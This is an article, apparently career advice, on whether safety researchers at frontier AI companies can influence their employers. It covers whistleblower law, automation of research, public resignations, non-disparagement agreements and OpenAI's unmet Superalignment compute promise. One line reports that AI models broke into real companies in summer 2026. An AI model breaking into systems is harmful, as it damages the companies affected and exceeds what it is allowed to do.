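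- A product engineer who comes across a danger by chance has no protection under this part of the act. California's general whistleblower law may help, but mainly if the engineer believes that the company has broken a law.
- Contractors and outside advisers are not covered employees.
- The act does not protect someone who takes the story to a journalist or posts it online.
- Many bad decisions are legal and fall short of a specific and substantial danger. An employee who thinks that a safety team has too little computing power, or that a competitor's release has made leaders careless, would struggle to qualify.
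- Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and staff there have to look mainly to British law.

Under the act, OpenAI could not lawfully have fired the two employees for emailing its executives if monitoring risks was part of their job and the danger they described was serious enough. But the executives could still have ignored the emails. Quiet punishment, such as leaving someone out of meetings, is also much harder to prove than a dismissal. The act makes it safer for some employees to speak up, but it makes leaders more likely to listen only when they fear what a regulator will do with a report.

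### How automation could weaken staff

All of this assumes companies need their staff, and automation could reduce that need. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work, so it does not mean the company could do without a quarter of its researchers.

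Staff have less bargaining power if AI can continue the research without them. As a simplified example, suppose that people lead all of a company's research in equal shares and a fifth of them walk out. The company loses 20% of its research until it can replace them. If AI leads 26% of the research and can continue without the people who left, the loss is about 15%. If AI leads 80%, the company loses only 4%, and leaders might prefer to accept the walkout and keep their plans.

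This could be wrong for a while, because people still supervise the AI. If each remaining researcher directs a large amount of automated work, a few resignations could stop more work than before. The people who understand how the whole training system works might then have more power than any researcher has now, while other employees would have less. A threat from 4,000 ordinary employees, like the one Google faced in 2018, would lose force before a threat from those few experts did.

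Safety researchers have no special protection from this. Those who mainly propose fixes for well-measured failures, which Chen and colleagues' agents can also do, would probably lose their bargaining power first.

Automation could also leave fewer employees to notice dangers and object to them. Legal protections for people who report a danger help only if someone has noticed it. If a handful of employees oversee work that once took hundreds, leaders have to persuade fewer people before going ahead with a risky plan, and there are fewer people who might warn the authorities.

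Automation is a good reason to take seriously the 80,000 Hours warning that insiders' influence may not last. It also makes the effectiveness trap more dangerous. Thomson's officials could expect the government to need officials the following year. A researcher who stays silent now to save influence for a more important decision is assuming that the company will still need them when that decision comes.

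## Weighing what departing staff say about their influence

People who resign publicly can describe how much influence they had at the company. Several people who worked on AI risk at OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned publicly since 2020. Some said that leaders had not listened to them. Others wanted more freedom or objected to something that had little to do with catastrophe, though journalists often describe all of these departures as safety resignations.

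### Who left and what they said

| Who | Left | Job | Main stated reason | Reported limited influence? | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Mostly research and policy | Distrust of leaders on safety | Yes, in general terms | Founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost trust in leaders to handle AGI | Yes | Founded the AI Futures Project |
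| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led the Superalignment team | Products came before safety | Yes | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | Freedom to publish, independence | Partly | Founded a nonprofit on AI auditing |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, November 2024 | Policy researcher | Could do more outside | Partly | Eleos AI, a nonprofit on AI welfare |
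| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety researcher | Several world crises, pressure on values | Partly | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes | Fellowship at Harvard |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Researcher on model training | Race to superintelligence | No example given | Left the industry |

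Leike gave the clearest report of limited influence. According to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities before reaching a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a large amount. OpenAI dissolved the team that week.

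As head of alignment, Leike could presumably raise concerns with leaders whenever he needed to, so his difficulty was persuading them. But he did not list the decisions he had tried to change, so outsiders cannot tell how often he lost or whether he won some smaller arguments.

Kokotajlo was more specific about what he had requested and who had the power to grant it. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. That request would have redirected the whole company, so its failure is weak evidence about a researcher's chances of getting one more test before a release.

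Anthropic's founders had far more authority at OpenAI than most candidates for safety jobs will ever have. Dario Amodei was its vice-president of research. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman had personal conflicts. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was very unproductive, and that it was better to find people you trust and pursue your own. His view is discouraging for a new hire who hopes to persuade a company to be more cautious. But the founders had a commercial reason to describe OpenAI as beyond persuasion, because they went on to compete with it.

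Someone can have a fair amount of influence inside a company and still expect to have more outside it. Brundage and Campbell both made this comparison when they left OpenAI. Brundage, who had spent more than six years there, gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. He also wanted to work on problems across the whole industry, but in his farewell post he still recommended OpenAI to many readers as a place to have a large effect. OpenAI disbanded his team. Campbell, who had worked with him, left a month later. She was unsettled by changes at the company and the loss of colleagues, and thought she could pursue the same mission better elsewhere.

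According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Sharma wrote in his letter that he worried about interconnected crises beyond AI and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". But he also listed work he was glad to have done at Anthropic, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use. The letter is therefore evidence both of frustration and that the direct work succeeded.

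Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI over advertising. She argued that people had confided in ChatGPT to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules on how it used that trust. She wrote in the New York Times that she no longer believed she could help the company get ahead of the problems it would create. OpenAI's leaders could ignore an economist about advertising and still listen to an alignment researcher about a dangerous model, but the commercial pressure she described could also weaken a safety framework.

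Losing trust in a company is also different from failing to influence it. One former OpenAI researcher said in early 2025 that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies were not. If the policies had been the reason, the researcher would first have found out what security measures OpenAI had and raised specific objections internally. Such a resignation can be well justified even though the person never tested how much influence they had.

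Some people lose their influence without leaving. Obsolete reported that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of Preparedness to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI's spokesperson said Candela was excited about the new work. A former senior employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". A list of resignations omits these changes, although they may matter more to the remaining safety staff.

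### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read resignation came from Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked outside the safety teams on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly as they would.

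Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He therefore gained nothing from making Anthropic look good, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to if the race continued. He does not appear to have described any decision he tried and failed to change. His case is evidence about the race and about what a resignation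 can do, but we can learn little from it about whether companies listen to their safety staff.

This resignation was unusual because people still at Anthropic publicly expressed agreement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

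Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a longer statement in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, that companies kept going because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible competitors, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution.

The beliefs were not new. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced systems. However, readers could easily have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee with four months' experience, which they could not do with the head of alignment science.

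Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by September 13 in *I Agree With Jacob*, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's.

paddo credits the replies from current staff for the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a view to themselves speak up once they see others do so. Fortune (2026) suggested a less flattering mechanism, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade: the more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, and so the more they repeat it.

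The timing also helped. AI models had broken into real companies that summer, and the midterm elections were two months away. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year, according to a count cited by Fortune. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had also prepared the announcement.

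On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve AI models more slowly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m. The next day, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

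Coxon and Amodei still wanted different things. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

### What leaving achieved by December 2026

It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation. Amodei had already signed the July letter calling for ways to pace AI research, and OpenAI had slowed work on Astra in August. Berkowitz also described a threat from Congress, and thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. Coxon probably made the statements come sooner and made silence more awkward for the other companies, but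 their leaders already had most of these reasons to speak.

The most concrete result concerns outside evaluators. In his essay, Amodei promised them the same access as employees so that they could check safety procedures and report incidents, and Altman promised access too. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, each with an agreed scope.

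If the resignation even partly led to this arrangement, Coxon did more by leaving than a researcher with four months at the company could have expected to do by staying. But neither company has said publicly when it began planning the arrangement, and the summer's break-ins were reason enough to consider it.

Another apparent result fits the dates less well. In an interview he gave on September 11, released the next day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Nolan had reported on September 9 that the planned listing had already slipped towards 2027.

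Much of what Coxon wanted has not happened. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. On November 19, the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. Nolan reported that Coxon was among them. No public count shows how many staff took Coxon's advice to rethink their work.

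Hubinger and Marks share the credit for whatever the resignation achieved. They might not have spoken so bluntly if nobody had resigned, but without their replies Coxon's posts might have reached only a few million people, as Leike's did. Anthropic does not appear to have punished either of them for replying. People who cannot afford to resign, or who think their research is too useful to abandon, can therefore still add a good deal to the effect of someone else's resignation.

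The other departures in the table suggest that a public resignation usually changes little. Eleven days after Leike explained his resignation, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now delay launches. He may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was also facing several scandals that month, and Altman sat on the committee until September 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have dropped advertising because of Hitzig's article. Two weeks after Sharma left, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, although his letter was not about that commitment. An employee who plans to resign publicly if all else fails will probably get results closer to these than to Coxon's.

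### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Kokotajlo's departure changed a company rule, and the evidence for this is unusually good. Until then, departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its net worth.

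Vox exposed the practice on May 17, 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to act on that threat. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would release them from the agreements and would not cancel their shares.

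The decision, the order of events and the identity of the person who refused to sign are all clear. Kokotajlo shares the credit with the journalist Kelsey Piper and with the people who gave her documents. Like most of the staff demands that succeeded, this one did not require OpenAI to delay a model.

The agreements distort the evidence about influence at OpenAI before that date. Someone who left in 2022 because leaders ignored them may have signed and kept quiet, and an outsider reading the public record would have counted them as satisfied. Friendly farewells from that period are also hard to interpret. When Ilya Sutskever left on May 14, 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn reported. No public evidence shows that a contract shaped those words, but readers at the time could not rule it out.

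Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained such clauses. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. The lack of criticism from early Anthropic staff is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks, though the clauses seem to have been less common there.

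Former staff can have reasons to stay silent even after a company releases them from a contract. They often still own shares that would lose value if the public turned against the company. They may also want a reference, or need the company's cooperation for their research. But someone who moves to a competitor can gain from making the old employer look careless.

### Why the number of critics says little

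People who leave a company are more likely to be unhappy with it than those who stay, who are more likely to believe in it. An estimate of influence based only on former staff will therefore usually be too low, and one based only on current staff will usually be too high.

Journalists add to the problem because they don't treat quiet departures as news. A researcher who got most of what they asked for, grew tired and moved to a university will rarely post about it online.

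Counting the critics does not solve this problem. Suppose two companies each lose 15% of their safety staff in a normal year. At both, one safety employee in five thinks the company is reckless and will say so publicly on leaving, whatever their reason for going.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 200 | 20 |
| Departures expected in a normal year | 30 | 3 |
| Actual departures | 30 | 8 |
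| Public critics expected | 6 | 0.6 |
| Actual public critics | 6 | 4 |

A candidate should worry more about Company B, which lost 40% of its team and has four critics, nearly seven times as many as expected. Company A has six critics and would get more bad press, but ordinary turnover would produce exactly that many if nothing had gone wrong that year.

Even at Company B, the figures only show that something changed. Leaders may have begun ignoring the team, or a competitor may have offered to double everyone's pay. The four critics may also have won several arguments before losing the one that made them leave.

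Real figures of this kind are rare. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI and that about 16 were left, a loss of about 47%. At a normal turnover rate of 15%, four or five people would have left in a year, and even at 30% only nine would have. If he was right, ordinary turnover does not fully explain the departures.

But he made his estimate from outside the company, after leaving in protest, and he defined safety work much more narrowly than Olson's later count of about 200 did. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people giving up one by one, which fits a slow loss of confidence better than a dispute over one decision.

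Anthropic has had far fewer public critics among its former staff, and only Sharma and Coxon appear in the table. Its safety staff may be more content, but they also had a strong financial reason to wait, because the company was heading for one of the largest share sales in history. If many of them leave during 2027, their departures will also be hard to interpret, since newly rich people often quit their jobs.

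Insiders can also know little about what happens outside their own team. One former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures there were so "siloed" that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it. Departing staff may therefore be unaware of effects their advice had elsewhere in the company, or of promises the company broke.

The most useful accounts may come from people who left for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a partner's job in another city. They no longer depend on the company, and they did not leave because they were dissatisfied. A candidate could ask the hiring manager for the names of the last five people to leave the team, whatever their reasons, and talk to as many as possible.

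### People who stayed, returned or moved to a competitor

Many people who know these companies well still choose to work at one. In a single post, for example, Marks both supported Coxon's warning and explained the choice to stay: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes." That reason is about the direct effect of Marks's work. Marks did not claim to be steering Anthropic, and nothing in the post suggests that staff who wanted to slow down had been able to make it happen.

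Leike moved to Anthropic within two weeks of explaining why he had left OpenAI. He evidently thought safety research inside a frontier company could still be worthwhile, but that OpenAI had become the wrong place for it. Anthropic's founders had made the same choice more than three years earlier. Their departures count against the idea that safety staff can influence any company they join, but support the narrower view that it matters which company they choose.

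John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment work when Leike left, disagreed with Leike about the company. When he also moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research. He denied that he was leaving for lack of support and said OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment.

Two people who held much the same responsibility within three months of each other gave opposite accounts of how much OpenAI's leaders supported the work. As a co-founder, Schulman may have had easier access to the other leaders, or OpenAI may have become more generous after the embarrassment in May. He may also have wanted to part on good terms. A candidate who had heard from only one of the two people would have had a badly incomplete picture. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months to join Thinking Machines, a new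 company that Lilian Weng, another former head of safety work at OpenAI, had also joined.

Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI as a director is harder to classify. It suggests he thinks OpenAI is worth trying to influence, at least from a position with formal power, but it offers little encouragement to anyone considering the kind of research job he left.

Moving to a more careful company may only postpone the problem. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust it to put safety first, and some people in AI safety now say the same of Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. Anthropic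 replied that it remained committed to showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

These critics are also a selected group, and the former employees were anonymous. But growth would reduce an employee's influence even if the culture stayed the same. Early on, a safety researcher at Anthropic was one of a few dozen people and could take an objection straight to a founder. The same researcher now works with thousands of colleagues, under several layers of managers, at a company with public shareholders. Even honest accounts of influence from Anthropic's first years therefore describe a job that the company can no longer offer.

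## Testing what a hiring pitch promises

Most candidates can't talk to many former employees, so they learn about a safety job mainly from the people trying to fill it. A sincere hiring pitch can still promise too much influence. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to a team researching how to control very advanced AI, because it included a number that outsiders could later compare with what the team received.

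### Why pitches overstate influence

A manager who makes a job sound influential may gain a hire within weeks, and the new employee discovers any exaggeration months later. Describing the job more modestly may lose the candidate to a competitor. Most managers of safety teams probably believe what they tell candidates, since they chose the same employer and have stayed.

Candidates have little to check the pitch against, because companies keep budgets, minutes of release meetings and lists of rejected proposals confidential. Candidates mostly hear about a few successes from people who took part in them.

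No frontier AI company appears to publish a comparison between what it told safety applicants and what they found after joining. A year later, an employee knows how accurate the hiring pitch was but has no obvious place to record it, and may already be interviewing the next candidates.

Choosing between offers adds another bias, even if every manager is honest. Suppose a candidate has three offers, and each job has a 2% chance of changing an important decision. Each manager estimates that chance with random errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest of the three estimates will be about 2.8%, so a candidate who picks the job with the highest estimate will overestimate its influence by about 40%.

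### How job seekers respond to a mission

Two sets of field experiments measured how people respond when an employer tells them about the good it does. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some workers read about the company's gifts to charity, while a control group read nothing extra. All then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. Burbano picked the actual payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had asked for that amount or less. Asking for more could lose workers the job but could not raise their pay, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

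Among the 434 workers in the final sample, the control group asked for 15.8 cents on average and the others for 14.0 cents, a marginally significant difference of 11%. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message reduced that premium by about 6 cents. Burbano ran a second experiment with a real start-up that was hiring freelancers for larger jobs. People who had learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less.

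Workers' survey answers suggested that they took the gifts to charity as a sign that the company would treat them fairly, though the message about the gifts didn't concern their own jobs. A candidate for a safety job could similarly assume that a company's leaders will listen to a new researcher because the company has expressed public concern about catastrophe.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job. They set up a real data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities and emailed details to the more than 1,100 people who replied. Each email offered either $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random. Some emails also included four sentences saying that the firm had charitable clients and served them at cost.

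Those four sentences were true, and they raised applications by about a quarter. Offering $15 an hour instead of $11 raised them by about 32%, so the message had roughly three-quarters of the effect of the higher wage. The people the message attracted also worked faster and more accurately. Hedblom and colleagues estimated that a firm with at least 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social responsibility and recover the cost through better recruits alone. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to advertise a mission whether or not its leaders care about it.

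These effects would probably differ in size at AI companies. The workers were choosing short jobs with low pay, while a candidate for a safety job can spend weeks on the decision and question future colleagues. But many of these candidates care far more about preventing catastrophe than a data-entry worker cares about discounts for charities. The messages described the employer's good works and made no claim that workers would influence the employer. The experiments are good evidence that a mission attracts applicants and can lower the pay they ask for, but they did not test whether anyone later felt misled.

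If a candidate would turn down a better-paid job because this one offers influence, they are accepting influence in place of extra salary, so the promise of influence deserves at least as much checking as the salary.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was also a job advertisement, aimed partly at machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. OpenAI promised them that "you could make enormous contributions". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

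The team had four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use vast computing power to multiply its work. The plan could not succeed without that power, so the promise of resources was central to the pitch.

OpenAI worded that promise in two ways. The opening lines introduced the new team and dedicated 20% of the computing power secured so far "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

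OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so that amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI also did not specify how it would spread the 20% over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

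The table shows what share of OpenAI's total computing power each version would have meant if the total had doubled every year, which is an invented growth rate.

| Version of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

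Someone who joined in autumn 2023 could have expected anything from 1% to 20% in the first year. The four years end in July 2027, so if OpenAI meant the third version, nobody could yet prove that it had broken its promise.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI gave it computing power through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

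The team still did some of its planned work. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while another said the team had faced it from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and he never returned to work after the crisis. Although OpenAI had made the promise publicly as a company, the team's resources seem to have depended heavily on his position.

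The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources' account matches the complaint Leike made publicly when he resigned.

In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that gave a more precise figure. It found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, well below the 5% a year that an even spread would have provided. This would fit the third version in the table if the percentages refer to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. But if OpenAI had intended to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it would have had little reason to disband the team in the first.

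Court testimony does not appear to have added a firmer number. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI policy researcher, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. Asked about the company's need for massive computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

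### How OpenAI explained the promise later

In summer 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or what percentage it was providing if it was not keeping that promise. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company still upheld the commitment. He said the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not to a single team.

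The original wording partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI had dedicated the computing power to a problem and expected many teams to work on it. But that problem was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. In the same announcement, OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate from the new team's work. If that work now counts towards the 20%, the company could meet the commitment without giving any more computing power to the research it had advertised. Kwon's reply also gave no figure for how much OpenAI had provided so far.

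News reports made the promise sound larger than it was. NDTV described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, without mentioning that it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. Candidates who rely on press reports may therefore expect more than the company promised. They should read the original announcement and ask the hiring manager about anything ambiguous.

### How the team ended

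OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it and days after Sutskever and Leike left. It reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

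In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported OpenAI's explanation that it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation instead of keeping them isolated, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The move could have helped, because researchers who work beside the people training the next model may find it easier to get a safety measure adopted. However, anyone who had joined OpenAI for a four-year programme on superintelligence no longer had that job.

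Campbell described a similar choice later that year, when OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team. Members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. The Mendocino Voice also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but Goldman and Kahn had reported it in May.

A candidate in autumn 2023 could not have predicted the board crisis. But they could probably have discovered the gap between the computing power promised to the team and its actual budget by asking how much it had that quarter and who could refuse its requests for more.

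### What more recent pitches claim

Anthropic told applicants in a standard passage of its 2025 job advertisements that the most valuable AI research would be "big science", and that the company worked as a single cohesive team on a few large projects. The passage describes how people work together. It doesn't promise a new safety researcher any authority or particular resources, and it mentions no past decision that staff changed. A new hire on a large shared project will mostly work on priorities that other people have set, though "cohesive" could suggest that everyone has a say. Anthropic has also kept growing, so applicants should ask how cohesive it still is.

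Holden Karnofsky made a more substantial case for working at Anthropic in 2025, arguing that competitors and regulators may copy what a frontier company tries first. Outsiders can check this by looking at whether competitors adopt a measure after Anthropic does. But the argument is about the company's influence on the world, and it can be right even if a new employee has no influence on the company. Karnofsky's close ties to Anthropic also give him strong reasons to think well of the company.

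Anthropic could better support its pitch to people who want evaluation jobs by citing the password-guessing problem in Mythos 5.1. Candidates can learn from the published account of the problem what the team found, what the company changed and what it left alone. An honest recruiter would add that the account doesn't describe how hard it was to get the changes made.

In 2025 interviews with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind were unusually modest about how much safety researchers can influence the company. They said these researchers have little formal authority. Between them, they also acknowledged that the company can make only a few safety changes at once and that few of its safety staff try to steer it. Both deserve credit for telling this to people they might want to recruit.

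Their account of past effects is harder to check. A candidate could ask Nanda, for example, which technique, once in a product, made it easier to get a related one adopted, when Google started using it, and what the product team wanted in return. The candidate should also ask how much computing power the team gets, because a team can get along well with product staff and still be short of chips.

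### How a claim grows

A true statement can leave a candidate with a much bigger claim in mind. This commonly happens in four ways:

- Access starts to sound like authority. "You will brief the chief executive" means that a leader will hear the employee, but the two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring also had their attention. The candidate needs to know what the chief executive did after the last few briefings.
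- A team's mission starts to sound like its budget. OpenAI gave the Superalignment team one of the most ambitious goals in the company and then refused its requests for chips. The size of the problem says nothing about how many people or chips the company will spend on it.
- The company's record starts to sound like the next hire's. Someone who joins Anthropic today had no part in its first safety framework, and the conditions that made it possible may have gone. A new hire might even add less because earlier staff succeeded, if they have already made the easy changes.
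- Successes appear without failures. A recruiter for the Superalignment team could truthfully have mentioned the December 2023 paper and left out the experiments that the team could not run.

### How to tell whether a job is safety work

An influential job is of little use to someone worried about catastrophe if most of the work makes models more capable. In July 2024, people in AI safety argued over an OpenAI advertisement for a researcher in "Alignment Science". The duties included designing new ways to use language models in alignment research. One critic thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capability job with a token mention of alignment.

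The head of the 80,000 Hours job board defended the listing by citing the team's stated purpose, which was to keep AI systems following human intent even after people could no longer supervise them directly. He doubted that this description was a plain lie, though he accepted that the team might have limited resources. He would change his mind if the team's published research did not match the description.

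The critic replied that the job could be a poor choice even if OpenAI was not lying. The company could be using "alignment" loosely, its staff could be deceiving themselves about how useful the work was, or they could be sincere but wrong about how to align a very capable system. In each case, the team would look much like a good safety team from outside.

The same task can serve safety or make AI more capable, so a job's duties don't settle which purpose it serves. Suppose a researcher trains a model to find mistakes in computer code. People could use the model to supervise an AI that writes code too complicated for them to check, and the company could also sell it as a better coding assistant. The Superalignment team's main goal, to build a system that could do alignment research, had the same problem, since such a system could probably do other AI research too.

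A candidate can learn more from what the team does when the two purposes conflict. A safety team should sometimes choose a project that does nothing for the product, or keep testing a method after it has become good enough to sell. If it has never done either, the safety purpose may not be affecting its choices. The team's publications from the past two years are a good place to start, but they can understate its safety work if the company keeps useful security work secret, or overstate it if the company publishes its most safety-focused papers while most of the staff work on the product.

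The job can also change during hiring. 80,000 Hours has heard that some companies steer applicants for safety roles towards other work. There can be good reasons for this, such as a better match with the applicant's skills. But someone who applied to study loss of control and is offered a job improving a coding product should assess the new job from scratch, without counting the company's reputation for safety or the pitch for the first job in its favour.

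### Questions to ask before accepting

The best time to ask difficult questions is between receiving an offer and accepting it, when the company has shown that it wants the candidate. The answers below are invented.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision did this team change in the past year? | "We asked for two more weeks of testing in March and got one. I can give you the dates." | "Leadership really values our input." |
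| What did leaders turn down? | "Four of our eleven proposals, including the one I cared about most." | "Nothing comes to mind." |
| How much computing power did you request last quarter, and how much did you get? | "We got about 60% of what we requested. The head of research can change that every quarter." | "Compute won't be a problem." |
| Who decides when you disagree with a product team? | "The vice-president of research. We lost the last two disagreements." | "We all want the same thing here." |
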